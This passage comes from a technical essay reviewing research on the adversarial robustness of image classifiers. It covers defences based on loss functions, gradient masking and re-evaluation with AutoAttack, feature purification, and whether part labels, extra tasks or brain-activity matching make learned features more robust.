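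Mustafa and colleagues added this loss to cross-entropy at several depths of the network. They reported 46.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD attacks with an L-infinity limit of 0.03, and took this as strong evidence that the choice of loss greatly affects vulnerability.

They also state that no attack can succeed if no allowed perturbation moves a picture's features by more than λ and pictures from different classes are always more than 2λ apart in feature space. That's correct, but the loss only measures distances between classes and doesn't limit λ. Multiplying all the features and centres by 10 lowers the loss from −20 to −200, but it also multiplies λ by 10, so the network is as easy to attack as before.

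The same problem affects any loss that depends only on the features of the training images. In the earlier two-number example, the features x1 and 100 × x2 get the same loss, but λ is a hundred times larger for 100 × x2.

Other losses fix the centres in advance. Pang and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which penalises the distance between a picture's features and a fixed centre for its class. The network then chooses the class with the nearest centre. *Beyond cross-entropy* (Ali, Migliorati and colleagues, 2020) also specifies the shape of each class. The outputs for a class should form a Gaussian cloud with a standard deviation of 1, centred 70 units along that class's own axis, so any two centres are about 99 standard deviations apart. The loss compares the mean and covariance of each class in a batch of pictures with these targets.

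There was already reason to doubt that such losses would help. Long training with ordinary cross-entropy also produces compact, widely separated classes, and Su and colleagues' attacks on networks in that state succeeded every time.

### Claimed and re-tested robustness

A fair test of a defence includes an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues define as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences and circumvented all of them, even though almost all of the original evaluations had included adaptive attacks. Pang and colleagues' loss was one of the thirteen, and its original evaluation had no adaptive attack.

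The original attacks on that network used cross-entropy, with the negative distance to each class centre as the logit. The highest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, so the gradient rounded to zero, leaving PGD without a usable gradient. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 24% to 18%. Tramèr and colleagues then dropped cross-entropy and moved the features towards the centre of each wrong class in turn, which lowered accuracy to below 0.5%.

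*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to automate part of this work. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation, and an attack that uses random search instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

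One of the PGD versions replaces cross-entropy with a ratio of logit gaps. For a correctly classified image, the basic form divides the gap between the highest and second-highest logits by the gap between the highest and third-highest. The toy network's logits for cat, dog and chicken were 3, 2 and 1, so the ratio is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the ratio, so large logits can't mask the gradient.

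The table compares published figures with Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

| Training method | Unaltered images | Robust accuracy, as published | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype conformity loss | 89.16% | 32.32% | 0.28% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 93.52% | 31.4% | 0.00% |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss with adversarial training | 80.89% | 55.0% | 43.48% |
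| Adversarial training alone | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

Croce and Hein list 32.32% as the published figure for the prototype conformity loss, while Mustafa and colleagues give 46.7% in their introduction. Almost none of the reported robustness remains, whichever figure is used.

The centre loss is an extreme case of gradient masking. PGD with cross-entropy left accuracy at 89.48%, while PGD with the ratio reduced it to zero. With the prototype conformity loss, even PGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 8.16%, so the original attacks were probably too weak or badly tuned.

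The centre loss might still make adversarially trained networks more robust. The network that combined the two methods was much smaller than the one with adversarial training alone, yet almost as robust. But the comparison doesn't include a network of the same size without the centre loss. Tramèr and colleagues also found that many such combined defences were less robust than adversarial training alone, because a network trained against a weak attack won't resist a strong one.

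Croce and Hein did not test the Gaussian loss, and Ali and colleagues' attacks on CIFAR-10 were mild. They ran PGD for only five steps, with perturbations of up to 0.006, about a fifth of the usual size. Their target of 70 for the correct output, with the others near zero, could also make the cross-entropy gradient extremely small.

### Penalising sensitive neurons

Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, worked on individual hidden features instead of class clusters. They measure how much a single neuron's output has to change before the network's decision changes. In the penultimate layer, the change that ties a wrong class c with the correct class k is

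(s_k − s_c) / (w_c − w_k)

where s_k and s_c are the logits and w_k and w_c are the neuron's readout weights for the two classes. For the toy network's second feature, the change that ties cat with chicken is (3 − 1)/(3 − (−1)) = 0.5. Raising that feature from 1 to 1.5 gives both classes a logit of 2.5.

Suri and Evans hoped to make networks robust by removing the most sensitive neurons, but removing the most sensitive 20% lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points and robustness by 3. They then tried a penalty that rises when a neuron's readout weights differ greatly between classes or when one neuron supplies a large share of a logit.

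On CIFAR-10, a VGG-19 network trained with this penalty classified 92.9% of unaltered images correctly, almost the same as a standard network. PGD with a limit of 8/255 succeeded against it 49.5% of the time. The same attack succeeded 50.7% of the time against an adversarially trained network, which classified only 78.3% of unaltered images correctly. The penalty therefore seemed to give about the same robustness as adversarial training with almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

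However, Suri and Evans's other results suggest gradient masking. They also attacked each network through its 16 most sensitive neurons, one at a time. This attack should be weaker than PGD, and it was weaker against the adversarially trained network, succeeding 47.9% of the time. It succeeded 66.9% of the time against the penalised network, so PGD had missed at least a quarter of the images on which an attack could succeed. Adversarial examples made for a standard network also fooled the penalised one at a high rate.

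The penalty limits how strongly the readout responds to the features, but the features can still change sharply in response to small changes in the image.

### Changing the images instead

Adversarial training keeps the category labels and the cross-entropy loss. It changes only the images, perturbing each one to raise the loss as much as possible within a limit ε.

For a linear classifier with two classes, the worst perturbation within an L-infinity limit of ε lowers the correct class's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Adversarial training therefore penalises large weights only to the extent that they make the score easier to change. In a deep network, the worst perturbation raises the loss by roughly ε times the steepness of the loss around each image, which depends on the feature map as well as the readout.

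This is hard to reconcile with the argument about category-only training. The method has no target for the hidden features, and the labels still name only the class, but the features become more robust. Robustness can therefore improve substantially without a fuller description of what the hidden layers should represent.

Defenders of the argument can answer that adversarial training adds the missing constraint by requiring the output to stay constant around each training image, so that each label covers a region of possible images instead of a single one. The labels don't contain the information needed to define that region, so somebody has to choose its size, ε, and how to measure distance. The choice can be wrong, as it was for the digit classifiers that ignored changes large enough to turn one digit into another.

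This answer saves only the narrower claim that standard training leaves the network's behaviour between training images unspecified.

### Small impurities in every neuron

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) explains how such a requirement could change the hidden features. In its model, each input is the sum of a few patterns, about k from a dictionary of d, plus noise. The dictionary patterns are perpendicular and have length 1, and each pattern in an input has a positive or negative strength. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of these strengths. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and each neuron responds only above a threshold.

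After standard training, many neurons have weights of roughly this form:

own pattern + (k/d) × sum of the other patterns, each with the sign that links it to the label

Allen-Zhu and Li call the added sum a dense mixture. It resembles the feature averaging that Li and colleagues studied, except that here each neuron has learned mostly one pattern and only a trace of the average.

Suppose d is 10,000 and k is 36. If each pattern present has a strength of about 1/6, the input has a length of about 1. The mixture gives each of the other patterns a weight of 0.0036. On an ordinary input, the contributions of the patterns present mostly cancel, so the mixture changes the neuron's response of 1/6 by only about 0.004.

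An attacker can shift all 10,000 patterns by 0.001 each, in whichever direction worsens the network's output. This perturbation has a length of 0.1, but it changes the mixture's response by 10,000 × 0.0036 × 0.001 = 0.036. With 36 active neurons, one for each pattern present, the output moves by about 1.3. A typical output is about 1 (ignoring the thresholds), so the answer changes. Without the mixtures, the same perturbation would move the output by only 0.036.

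The mixtures build up because gradient descent moves each neuron's weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, including the signed sum of all the patterns. When the noise is strong, this sum is useless as a classifier on its own, but it does almost no harm on ordinary inputs, so standard training doesn't remove it. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the network becomes almost perfectly accurate on normal data while its robust accuracy stays near zero, even with unlimited data and a penalty on the size of the weights. The perturbation that causes the errors depends on the data and not on the particular network, so it also works on separately trained networks.

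Adversarial training feeds the network inputs that make the mixtures respond strongly. On these inputs the mixtures raise the loss, so gradient descent removes them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this makes the network robust to every perturbation of length up to slightly below 1/√k, even if training uses only a one-step attack. The total change to the weights is tiny compared with their size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this process feature purification because it mostly cleans the existing features instead of replacing or discarding them.

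They also found signs of purification in deeper networks. A ResNet-34 with standard training on CIFAR-10 was over 80% accurate on unaltered images and 0% accurate under an L2 attack. Adversarial training then raised its accuracy under attack to more than 42%, with more than 65% on unaltered images, while the weights of most neurons kept nearly the same direction. This could also explain why Suri and Evans couldn't make a network robust by removing neurons. If the brittle part is a small component of almost every neuron, there is no separate group of bad neurons to remove.

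The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and this artificial kind of data, and the thresholds follow a preset schedule instead of being learned. Allen-Zhu and Li note that for some other data, such as simple Gaussian clouds, standard training finds the most robust network, so they attribute the mixtures to the combination of gradient descent and the structure of the data. If the account holds for real images, category-only training learns most of each feature correctly, and the brittle part is small but shared by many neurons.

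### Wheels on cars and trucks

Category labels cause a different problem during adversarial training, called robust overfitting. Robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images, but on test images it peaks and then falls. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) connects this with the loss of cross-class features, which are cues that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks.

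They measured how much a network uses such features by multiplying each hidden feature by its readout weight for the correct class. They averaged the results for each class, took the cosine between every two classes, and added up the positive values. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the results were:

| Stage of adversarial training | Use of cross-class features | Robust accuracy on test images |
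|---|---|---|
| After 10 passes through the data | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Most robust point | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| End of training | 9.0 | 42.5% |

Wheels help a network distinguish a car from a frog, but they also raise the truck logit. An ordinary category label is one-hot, so it gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Wei and colleagues argue that a network can eventually lower its training loss further only by relying less on wheels and more on cues unique to cars.

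They prove a version of this for three classes. Each class has one cue of its own and shares one cue with each of the others. Every cue that is present has average strength μ and standard deviation σ. When the network compares the correct class with another class, the cue they share cancels out, so each of the two comparisons depends on a different shared cue. The training loss counts only the closer comparison, which depends on the weaker of these two cues, whose average strength is μ − σ/√π. Their formula implies that adversarial training stops using shared cues once ε exceeds (μ − σ/√π)/2, but keeps using a class's own cue until ε reaches μ/2. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, these limits are about 0.36 and 0.5.

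Dropping the shared cues lowers the training loss, but Wei and colleagues prove that giving them some weight, up to the weight of a class's own cue, always raises the probability of a correct answer under attack.

Softer labels can preserve the shared features. In knowledge distillation, a network learns partly from the probabilities that another network, the teacher, assigns to each category. For a picture of a car, the teacher might assign a 10% probability to truck, so training penalizes the network less for responding to the wheels. When Wei and colleagues added distillation to adversarial training, the network's use of shared features hardly fell between the most robust point in training and the end. They cite earlier work in which softer labels raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%.

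A teacher trained on the same category labels adds no new information from people. If it still helps, part of the problem is that the labels are all-or-nothing, not only that they lack detail.

The evidence from real networks is only a correlation, because Wei and colleagues didn't restore the shared features while keeping everything else the same. They also measured the features on attacked images, so a fall in robustness could itself have lowered the score.

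Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give a different explanation of robust overfitting. Some training images are untypical of their class or mislabelled, and adversarial perturbations make these much harder to learn. The network began to fit the 10,000 hardest images in CIFAR-10 late in adversarial training, just as robust accuracy on test images began to fall. Lee and colleagues interpret this as memorisation of the labels. Leaving the hard images out later in training improved robustness, and so did softening each label in proportion to the image's difficulty. Soft labels may therefore help by preventing memorisation, by preserving shared features, or both.

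### How large is the remaining gap?

The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison correctly classified 89.69% of unaltered images and 59.53% under AutoAttack with pixel changes limited to 8/255. It and the runner-up used adversarial training with additional unlabelled images. The original form of adversarial training reached 44.04% under the same attack, so much of the progress up to then came from more images rather than more detailed labels.

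Progress on ImageNet has been larger. The network that Croce and Hein tested was correct on 63.4% of unaltered images and 27.6% under AutoAttack with a limit of 4/255. In Reznik and colleagues' 2026 comparison, the best defended classifier, Swin-L, scored 79.7% and 62.3% with the same limit. The gap shrank from about 36 points to 17, but Swin-L is a much larger network, so the improvement doesn't come from the training method alone. Ordinary adversarial training of smaller networks still leaves a wide gap. On CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues' baseline scored 87.19% on unaltered images and 51.80% under attack.

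Perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255 leave a picture looking the same to a person, so people should lose almost no accuracy where these networks lose 17 to 35 points. Larger perturbations can affect people too. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment in which Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo attacked adversarially trained networks with perturbations of L2 length up to 30. These perturbations also changed how people classified the pictures after seeing them for up to 0.8 seconds, while random perturbations of the same length had no effect. For comparison, two ImageNet pictures typically differ by about 130, and changing every pixel value by 4/255 produces a perturbation of length about 6.

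### Repair or patch?

The essay treats this experiment as a sign that adversarial training brings a network's decision boundaries closer to human ones. To change the network's answer, an attacker then has to change what the picture shows, for example by deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7. A commenter on the essay objected that adversarial training is "merely patching symptoms" because it makes the network rely less on certain features without fixing the underlying problem. It also requires the designer to decide in advance what an attacker may do.

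Both descriptions fit some of the evidence. Feature purification would be a repair, because it removes a small defect from a feature and leaves the rest intact. But a network that stops using wheels to recognise cars loses a useful feature and becomes less robust on new images.

If adversarial training only patched the attack used in training, it should give little protection against a different one. Suri and Evans's results allow a rough test. PGD with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 succeeded 50.7% of the time against a CIFAR-10 network trained against that limit, and 71.2% of the time against one trained to resist L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. The higher rate may reflect the size of the perturbations as well as their type. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.7, more than three times the second network's training limit.

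In the reverse comparison, L2 attacks of length 0.5 succeeded 34.4% of the time against the network trained with the L-infinity limit, and 34.8% against the one trained on L2 attacks. So the protection did carry over to another way of measuring distance when the perturbations weren't larger. Both tests still involve only small changes to pixel values, and the commenter was mainly worried about an adversary with no such limit.

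## Do more detailed labels or other tasks make features more robust?

Adversarial training makes features more robust by changing the training images. If adversarial vulnerability arises because category labels specify so little, more detailed labels should also make features more robust, without altered images, and networks that never learned categories shouldn't have this vulnerability. Li and colleagues proved that finer labels are enough for robustness in their artificial setting, and they cite experiments with labelled object parts as consistent with their theory.

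### Recognising an object by its parts

In the best known of these experiments, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (*Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, 2022) built two-stage classifiers. A segmenter first assigns every pixel to the background or to an object part, such as the head, body, foot or tail of a quadruped. A small second network then names the object from this map alone. One version of the second network receives the map shrunk to a 4 by 4 grid. Another receives five numbers per part: a confidence score, the two coordinates of the part's centre, and measures of its height and width.

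The training loss is a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one for the object's class and one for the part at each pixel. The map in the middle of the network therefore has its own target, which ordinary classifiers lack, according to the argument about category-only training.

The main data set, Part-ImageNet, has 24,095 photographs in 11 broad groups, such as quadrupeds and reptiles. The table gives results for the version with the 4 by 4 grid. The attack is AutoAttack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255.

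| Network | Training | Part labels | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Standard | No | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Part model | Standard | Yes | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | No | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| Part model | Adversarial | No | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| Part model | Adversarial | Yes | 85.6% | 39.4% |

With standard training, robust accuracy was zero with or without part labels. The labels might still have helped against smaller perturbations, since an attack that completely defeats both networks doesn't show which is more robust.

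The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the part labels. The labels raised accuracy on unaltered images by 8.7 percentage points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.2. In the version with five numbers per part, the changes were +8.4 and −0.7. So the part model's advantage of about two points over ResNet-50 under attack came from its architecture. The claim by Sitawarin and colleagues that most of the improvement comes from the part labels is true only of accuracy on unaltered images.

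Their larger claims come from TRADES, a training method that lets researchers choose how much clean accuracy to give up for robustness. At a clean accuracy of 83.4%, robust accuracy was 31.2% for ResNet-50 and 38.0% for the part model. With clean accuracy near 91%, the figures were 7.7% and up to 24.1%. The part model's better trade-off is valuable, and the part labels may well contribute to it, because higher clean accuracy leaves more to give up for robustness. But the models differ in both architecture and labels, so these comparisons can't show how much the labels contributed.

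Other variations also suggest that the labels matter little for robustness. When only some of the training images had part labels, clean accuracy fell but robust accuracy stayed about the same. Replacing each part's outline with a single point gave 82.6% clean accuracy and 39.7% robust accuracy. By contrast, doubling the number of training images, with category labels only, raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy from 37.7% to 41.9%.

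### Why a named part can still be brittle

Training a network to label an object's parts doesn't make those labels hard to change. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked the segmenter directly and measured how many pixels it still assigned to the right part. The share was 9.6% for the part model with standard training and 62.6% for the adversarially trained one. Although people had chosen meaningful parts such as "head" as labels, the network with standard training had learned to detect them in a brittle way.

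In the earlier two-number example, x2 is always a hundredth of x1. Suppose each example also has a part label, "wheel" for the positive class and "no wheel" for the negative class. The brittle feature 100 × x2 predicts this label as well as the robust feature x1 does, so the extra loss can't favour x1. An extra label rules out a brittle feature only if that feature fails to predict the label on the training data.

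The part models did improve in other ways. With standard training, accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions rose from 82.3% with ResNet-50 to 85.5% with the part models, and accuracy on objects pasted onto misleading backgrounds rose from 58.6% to 65.1%. Those tests replace or degrade parts of the picture without searching for the worst possible change. A network can learn to ignore the background and still change its output sharply when the object's pixels change slightly.

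### Part labels for all of ImageNet

In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used part labels on a much larger scale, applying them directly to the hidden layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 100 photographs for each of 910 ImageNet categories, and the researchers reused outlines from an earlier data set for the other 90. A segmentation network trained on these outlines then labelled the remaining training images.

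During training, small extra layers predict the part map from the classifier's hidden features at three depths. The researchers remove these layers afterwards, so the finished network has the same architecture as one trained on categories alone. They trained both networks adversarially, with the same recipe and an L-infinity limit of 4/255. They then tested both with AutoAttack on 10,000 images, including some kinds of perturbation not used in training. The L1 norm in the table is the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

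| Perturbation | Category labels | Category and part labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| L1, 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| L2, 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |

One percentage point is about the margin of error for a single robust accuracy measurement near 38% on 10,000 images. But the part-labelled network did better in every row, and a similar experiment with 200 classes and a different architecture also showed a gain of about a point (from 48.0% to 48.9%). So the benefit is probably real but small.

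It also depended on the details of the method:

- When the extra layers predicted parts only from the last block of the network, robust accuracy at 4/255 was 36.9%, lower than with category labels alone.
- Using all three depths but removing the links that pass information from later blocks to earlier ones also gave 36.9%.
- Outlines of whole objects instead of parts gave 37.3%.
- Using only the hand-drawn part labels, without the automatic ones, gave 33.0%. Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that the network overfitted the images that had them.

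All four of these networks had more information about their training images than the category-only network did, but were less robust at 4/255. Picking the best of several designs may also have slightly exaggerated its lead.

They also measured whether the networks and people made mistakes on the same distorted images, on a scale where zero means no more agreement than chance. Part labels raised the score of a network with standard training from 0.195 to 0.204, while adversarial training without part labels raised it to 0.252. By this measure too, adversarial training brought the network much closer to human vision than part labels did.

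### More tasks, same image

A network can also learn more about an image by doing several tasks with it. In *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020) suggest that deep networks are vulnerable partly because people train them on too few tasks. Each of their networks has one encoder, which computes hidden features for all the tasks, and a separate decoder for each task, such as estimating the distance to every point in a scene.

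Their theorem concerns an attacker who tries to raise the average loss over M tasks. Suppose each task's loss has an input gradient of length 1, and every two of these gradients have a correlation of ρ. The gradient of the average loss then has a typical length of

√((1 + (M − 1) × ρ) / M)

With nine unrelated tasks, ρ is 0 and the length is 1/3, so a small perturbation can raise the average loss only a third as fast as it could raise the loss of a single task. If ρ is 0.5, the length is about 0.75. The gradients partly cancel because a change that harms one task may not affect another, or may help it.

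This makes a joint attack harder, but it doesn't mean the features are better. In the example with nine unrelated tasks, an attacker who targets only one of them still has a gradient of length 1. Mao and colleagues took a trained segmentation network, treated each output pixel as a task, and computed the joint gradient for larger and larger random sets of pixels. The gradient shrank as they counted more pixels, even though the network, and therefore the robustness of its features, stayed the same.

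Attacks on a single task are therefore the better test. Mao and colleagues also ran these on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, using 100 steps of PGD and a limit of 4/255. A network trained only to estimate depth had an average error of 1.80 on unaltered images and 10.8 under attack. Adding segmentation as a second task lowered the error under attack to 9.69, and adding image reconstruction instead of segmentation lowered it to 9.74. The segmentation score, which measures how well predicted regions overlap the true ones, fell under attack from 48.6 to 10.2 without a second task and from 49.6 to 11.2 with image reconstruction.

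These comparisons use the same images, encoder and attack, so the second task seems to help. But its effect is small compared with adversarial training. For the same kind of network and size of perturbation, adversarial training lowered the depth error under attack to 2.85, though it raised the error on unaltered images to 2.24.

Mao and colleagues also trained 110 networks on pairs of tasks from Taskonomy, a collection of indoor scenes. Performance on the main task under attack improved in 90 of them, and the average improvement across all 110 was about 10%. One kind of depth estimation improved by 59% when segmentation was the second task, but networks whose main task was reconstructing the image did slightly worse on average.

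### Does the gain survive other tests?

Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness in Multi-Task Learning*, repeated the study with 935 combinations of the same 11 indoor tasks. They confirmed the benefit for attacks with an L2 limit, the case the theorem covers. The benefit wasn't reliable with L-infinity limits, whether the attacker targeted one task or all of them. It also became unreliable with perturbations above 4/255 or with larger encoders. When the attacker targeted one task, 80% of the multi-task networks with ResNet-50 or ResNet-152 encoders were more vulnerable than networks trained on that task alone.

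The two studies are less contradictory than they look because their methods differed. Mao and colleagues limited their single-task attacks to 4/255 and used a small ResNet-18 for the indoor scenes, while Ghamizi and colleagues usually allowed 8/255. Mao and colleagues also compared errors under attack, whereas Ghamizi and colleagues measured how much the error grew relative to the error on clean images.

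These measures can disagree about which network is more robust. Suppose a single-task network's error goes from 2.0 to 10, and a multi-task network's error goes from 1.8 to 9.5. The multi-task network has the lower error under attack but the larger relative increase (428% versus 400%). A second task that mainly improves performance on clean images can therefore reduce the error under attack while making the relative increase larger.

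Ghamizi and colleagues also tried giving vulnerable tasks less weight. This greatly improved robustness against ordinary PGD, but the improvement vanished under Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, and under a new attack that accounts for the task weights. The weighting had apparently only masked the gradients. However, they found that carefully chosen tasks can make a network more robust, and concluded that the vulnerability of each added task matters more than the number of tasks.

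An attack on the summed loss can also make a task seem robust by barely testing it. If one task's gradient is ten times as long as another's, the sum points almost entirely in the direction that harms the first task. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Task Models Adversarial Attacks*, found that segmentation dominated the sum in this way. They therefore divide each task's gradient by that task's current loss before adding the gradients. The resulting attack was the most effective on 7 of 8 networks for one set of indoor scenes and on 6 of 8 for another.

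Zhang and colleagues also varied how many layers the tasks shared. Sharing more layers increased the damage that an attack on one task did to the others, by a factor of about 23 for attacks on segmentation, about 1.9 for depth and about 3.1 for surface orientation. This fits poorly with the idea that extra tasks make shared features more robust. Disturbing shared features does more damage when the network relies on them more.

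Extra tasks may still help when added to adversarial training. In Mao and colleagues' experiments on street scenes, adding segmentation to an adversarially trained depth network lowered its error under attack from 2.85 to 2.61. *GAT* (2023) combines adversarial training with auxiliary tasks and reports 56.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-50, higher than eight other versions of adversarial training.

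### Networks without category labels

The depth network is the simplest counterexample to the claim that category labels cause the weakness. It was trained to predict a distance for every pixel, which is far more detailed than a class name, yet a perturbation of 4/255 multiplied its error by six. However, researchers often start such networks from weights trained on ImageNet categories, so a depth network can inherit category-trained features. Segmentation networks are a weaker test because they still predict a category, for each pixel instead of each picture.

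Reconstruction doesn't guarantee robustness either. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to reconstruct their input, without any classes, and some were still easy to attack.

Networks that learn by matching different crops of the same image aren't necessarily closer to human vision either. In Feather and colleagues' experiments, people couldn't recognise these networks' metamers, which are images generated to produce nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image. This failure reflects excessive invariance, though, rather than oversensitivity to small changes.

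Image-text models learn from captions, which can mention an object's colour, position and surroundings. The experiment with CLIP shows that captions don't prevent attacks, but it used too few pictures to show whether they make attacks harder.

A classifier that works through a generative model has to account for the whole image. This helped against misleading shortcuts in Li, Kumar and Pathak's tests, but learning to model images didn't protect the older network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked. Better image models might resist attacks better, but this is hard to measure because many of them add random noise at each step. An attack that doesn't average over the noise can fail even when adversarial examples exist.

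### Recognising drones

A one-class classifier recognises one kind of object and rejects everything else. Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification*, trained such classifiers to detect drones, using birds and airliners as examples of what to reject. The study tests whether a network's brittle features have to be useful for its task, as the account by Ilyas and colleagues suggests. It doesn't test training without categories, because the classifiers used fixed encoders already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

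Lau and colleagues adapted the experiment in which a new network learns from perturbed, randomly relabelled images, using "drone" and "not drone" as the labels. They tested the new classifier on other images altered in the same way. With L-infinity limits of 0.25 and 0.5, it was almost perfect for two of the three encoders, MobileNetV3 and ResNet-18. It did no better than chance for EfficientNetB0. They conclude that networks sometimes learn brittle, useless features as an unwanted side effect of training.

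The conclusion is plausible, and it fits Nakkiran's finding that some adversarial examples contain no useful pattern. But a limit of 0.25 allows changes of 64 brightness steps out of 255, which is eight times the usual size for CIFAR-10 and easy for people to see. Lau and colleagues chose such large perturbations because attacks of 4/255 had only a mild effect on their classifiers. When they repeated the relabelling experiment with 4/255, the new classifiers did better than chance for all three encoders, including EfficientNetB0. The evidence for useless features therefore comes from one encoder and perturbations much larger than an explanation of adversarial examples has to cover.

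### Categories, natural data or the wrong kind of label?

Depth estimation and reconstruction didn't produce robust features either, so the problem isn't specific to category labels. A depth loss, like a category loss, scores only the network's outputs on the training images. Neither loss constrains the network on inputs between those images, so it can be brittle there whatever its outputs represent. More detailed labels would differ only in degree, perhaps by ruling out a few more of the brittle solutions.

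Another possible explanation is that standard training on natural images produces brittle features whatever the task. This fits the results for the depth, segmentation and part-based networks, but those networks share both the type of data and the training method, so the results can't show which is responsible. Training on natural images doesn't always leave a network as vulnerable, because adversarial training on the same street scenes removed most of the damage to depth estimates. Lau and colleagues also cite evidence from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that non-robust features transfer poorly to other tasks. If each task has its own brittle patterns, adding a task could give a network new ones to learn without removing the old ones.

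Another possible explanation is that the added supervision was of the wrong kind. Part outlines and depth maps describe each training image more fully, but they don't specify how the model should respond when the image changes slightly. This would explain why part labels greatly improved clean accuracy but only slightly improved robust accuracy. However, people could use it to explain away any failure unless they say in advance which labels should work.

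The theory of feature averaging predicts that more detailed labels should help when they separate cues that a class label merges. Part labels seem to do this, but they are an imperfect test because a photograph shows several parts at once, whereas each example in the theory contains a single cue. Sitawarin and colleagues' result with standard training doesn't show whether part labels help, because both networks scored zero under attack. A fairer test would be to train the same part model in the standard way with and without part labels, then measure the smallest perturbation that makes each version fail.

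Supervision could also come from a system that already resists small perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make "robustified" images, and standard training on those images produced a more robust network. Brain recordings are another possible source, because the perturbations that fool networks rarely fool people.

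## Does matching brain activity make features more robust?

The human visual system presumably computes features that small perturbations barely change. Recordings of brain activity contain some information about these features that category labels lack. Neural guidance trains a network to match the recorded activity while it also learns to classify.

### Two losses

In a common version, a second linear layer, the neural head, sits beside the readout on top of the penultimate layer. It tries to predict the brain's response to the same picture. Training minimises

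L = cross-entropy + α × ‖predicted response − brain response‖²

where α sets the weight of the second loss. The toy network's picture of a cat had a cross-entropy of 0.41. Suppose the neural head predicts a response of (0.5, −0.2) and the recorded response is (0.8, 0.2). The squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, so with α = 0.5 the total loss is about 0.54.

The second loss, which matches brain activity, can train features that the category labels don't constrain. With 50 classes and 512 hidden features, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to those features lies in at most 49 dimensions. A neural head with 1,084 outputs, the number that Shao and colleagues used for one brain region, can provide a gradient in all 512. But moving the features along directions that the classifier ignores can't change its decision, so constraining those directions doesn't by itself defend against adversarial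 attacks. To improve robustness, neural guidance has to change what the earlier layers compute.

Matching brain activity also shares a weakness with part labels and depth maps, because the extra loss evaluates the network only on the training pictures. A brain target therefore rules out only brittle features that fail to predict brain activity on those pictures. To teach a network directly how the brain tolerates small perturbations, researchers would also need brain responses to perturbed pictures, but the main studies use unperturbed ones.

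### Mouse recordings and a simulated visual cortex

Early work, reviewed in *Monkey upload* (Jain, Sumbetla and Cottrell, 2026), concentrated on V1, the primary visual cortex, which responds to simple features such as edges and bars. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues matched an early layer of a ResNet-18 to predicted responses from mouse V1 and reported better resistance to random noise and adversarial attacks. A year later, Federer and colleagues found that matching a network to V1 recordings improved its accuracy and made it less sensitive to wrong training labels. However, random data with similar statistics helped about as much, so the benefit may have come from a general constraint on the network rather than from information about vision in the recordings.

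In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) put a fixed simulation of V1 in front of an ordinary network. They reported greater robustness to both adversarial attacks and common image corruptions, and found that all parts of the simulation contributed. One part is random noise, which imitates the variability of real neurons. The noise stays on during testing, so it can mask gradients.

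Hoak, Li and McDaniel, in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tried to run AutoAttack on seven of these networks but had to exclude them because the networks altered or masked the gradients. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated the networks' robustness. The warning is reasonable, but an attack that can't run doesn't show that a network is vulnerable. To settle the question, researchers would need an adaptive attack that averages the gradient over many samples of the noise.

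### Seven regions of the visual system

Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran the most detailed test of neural guidance in *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*, first released as *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, a public collection of functional MRI scans of people looking at photographs. Functional MRI measures brain activity indirectly, through blood oxygen, in small cubes of tissue. The main results come from one person's responses to 9,841 photographs.

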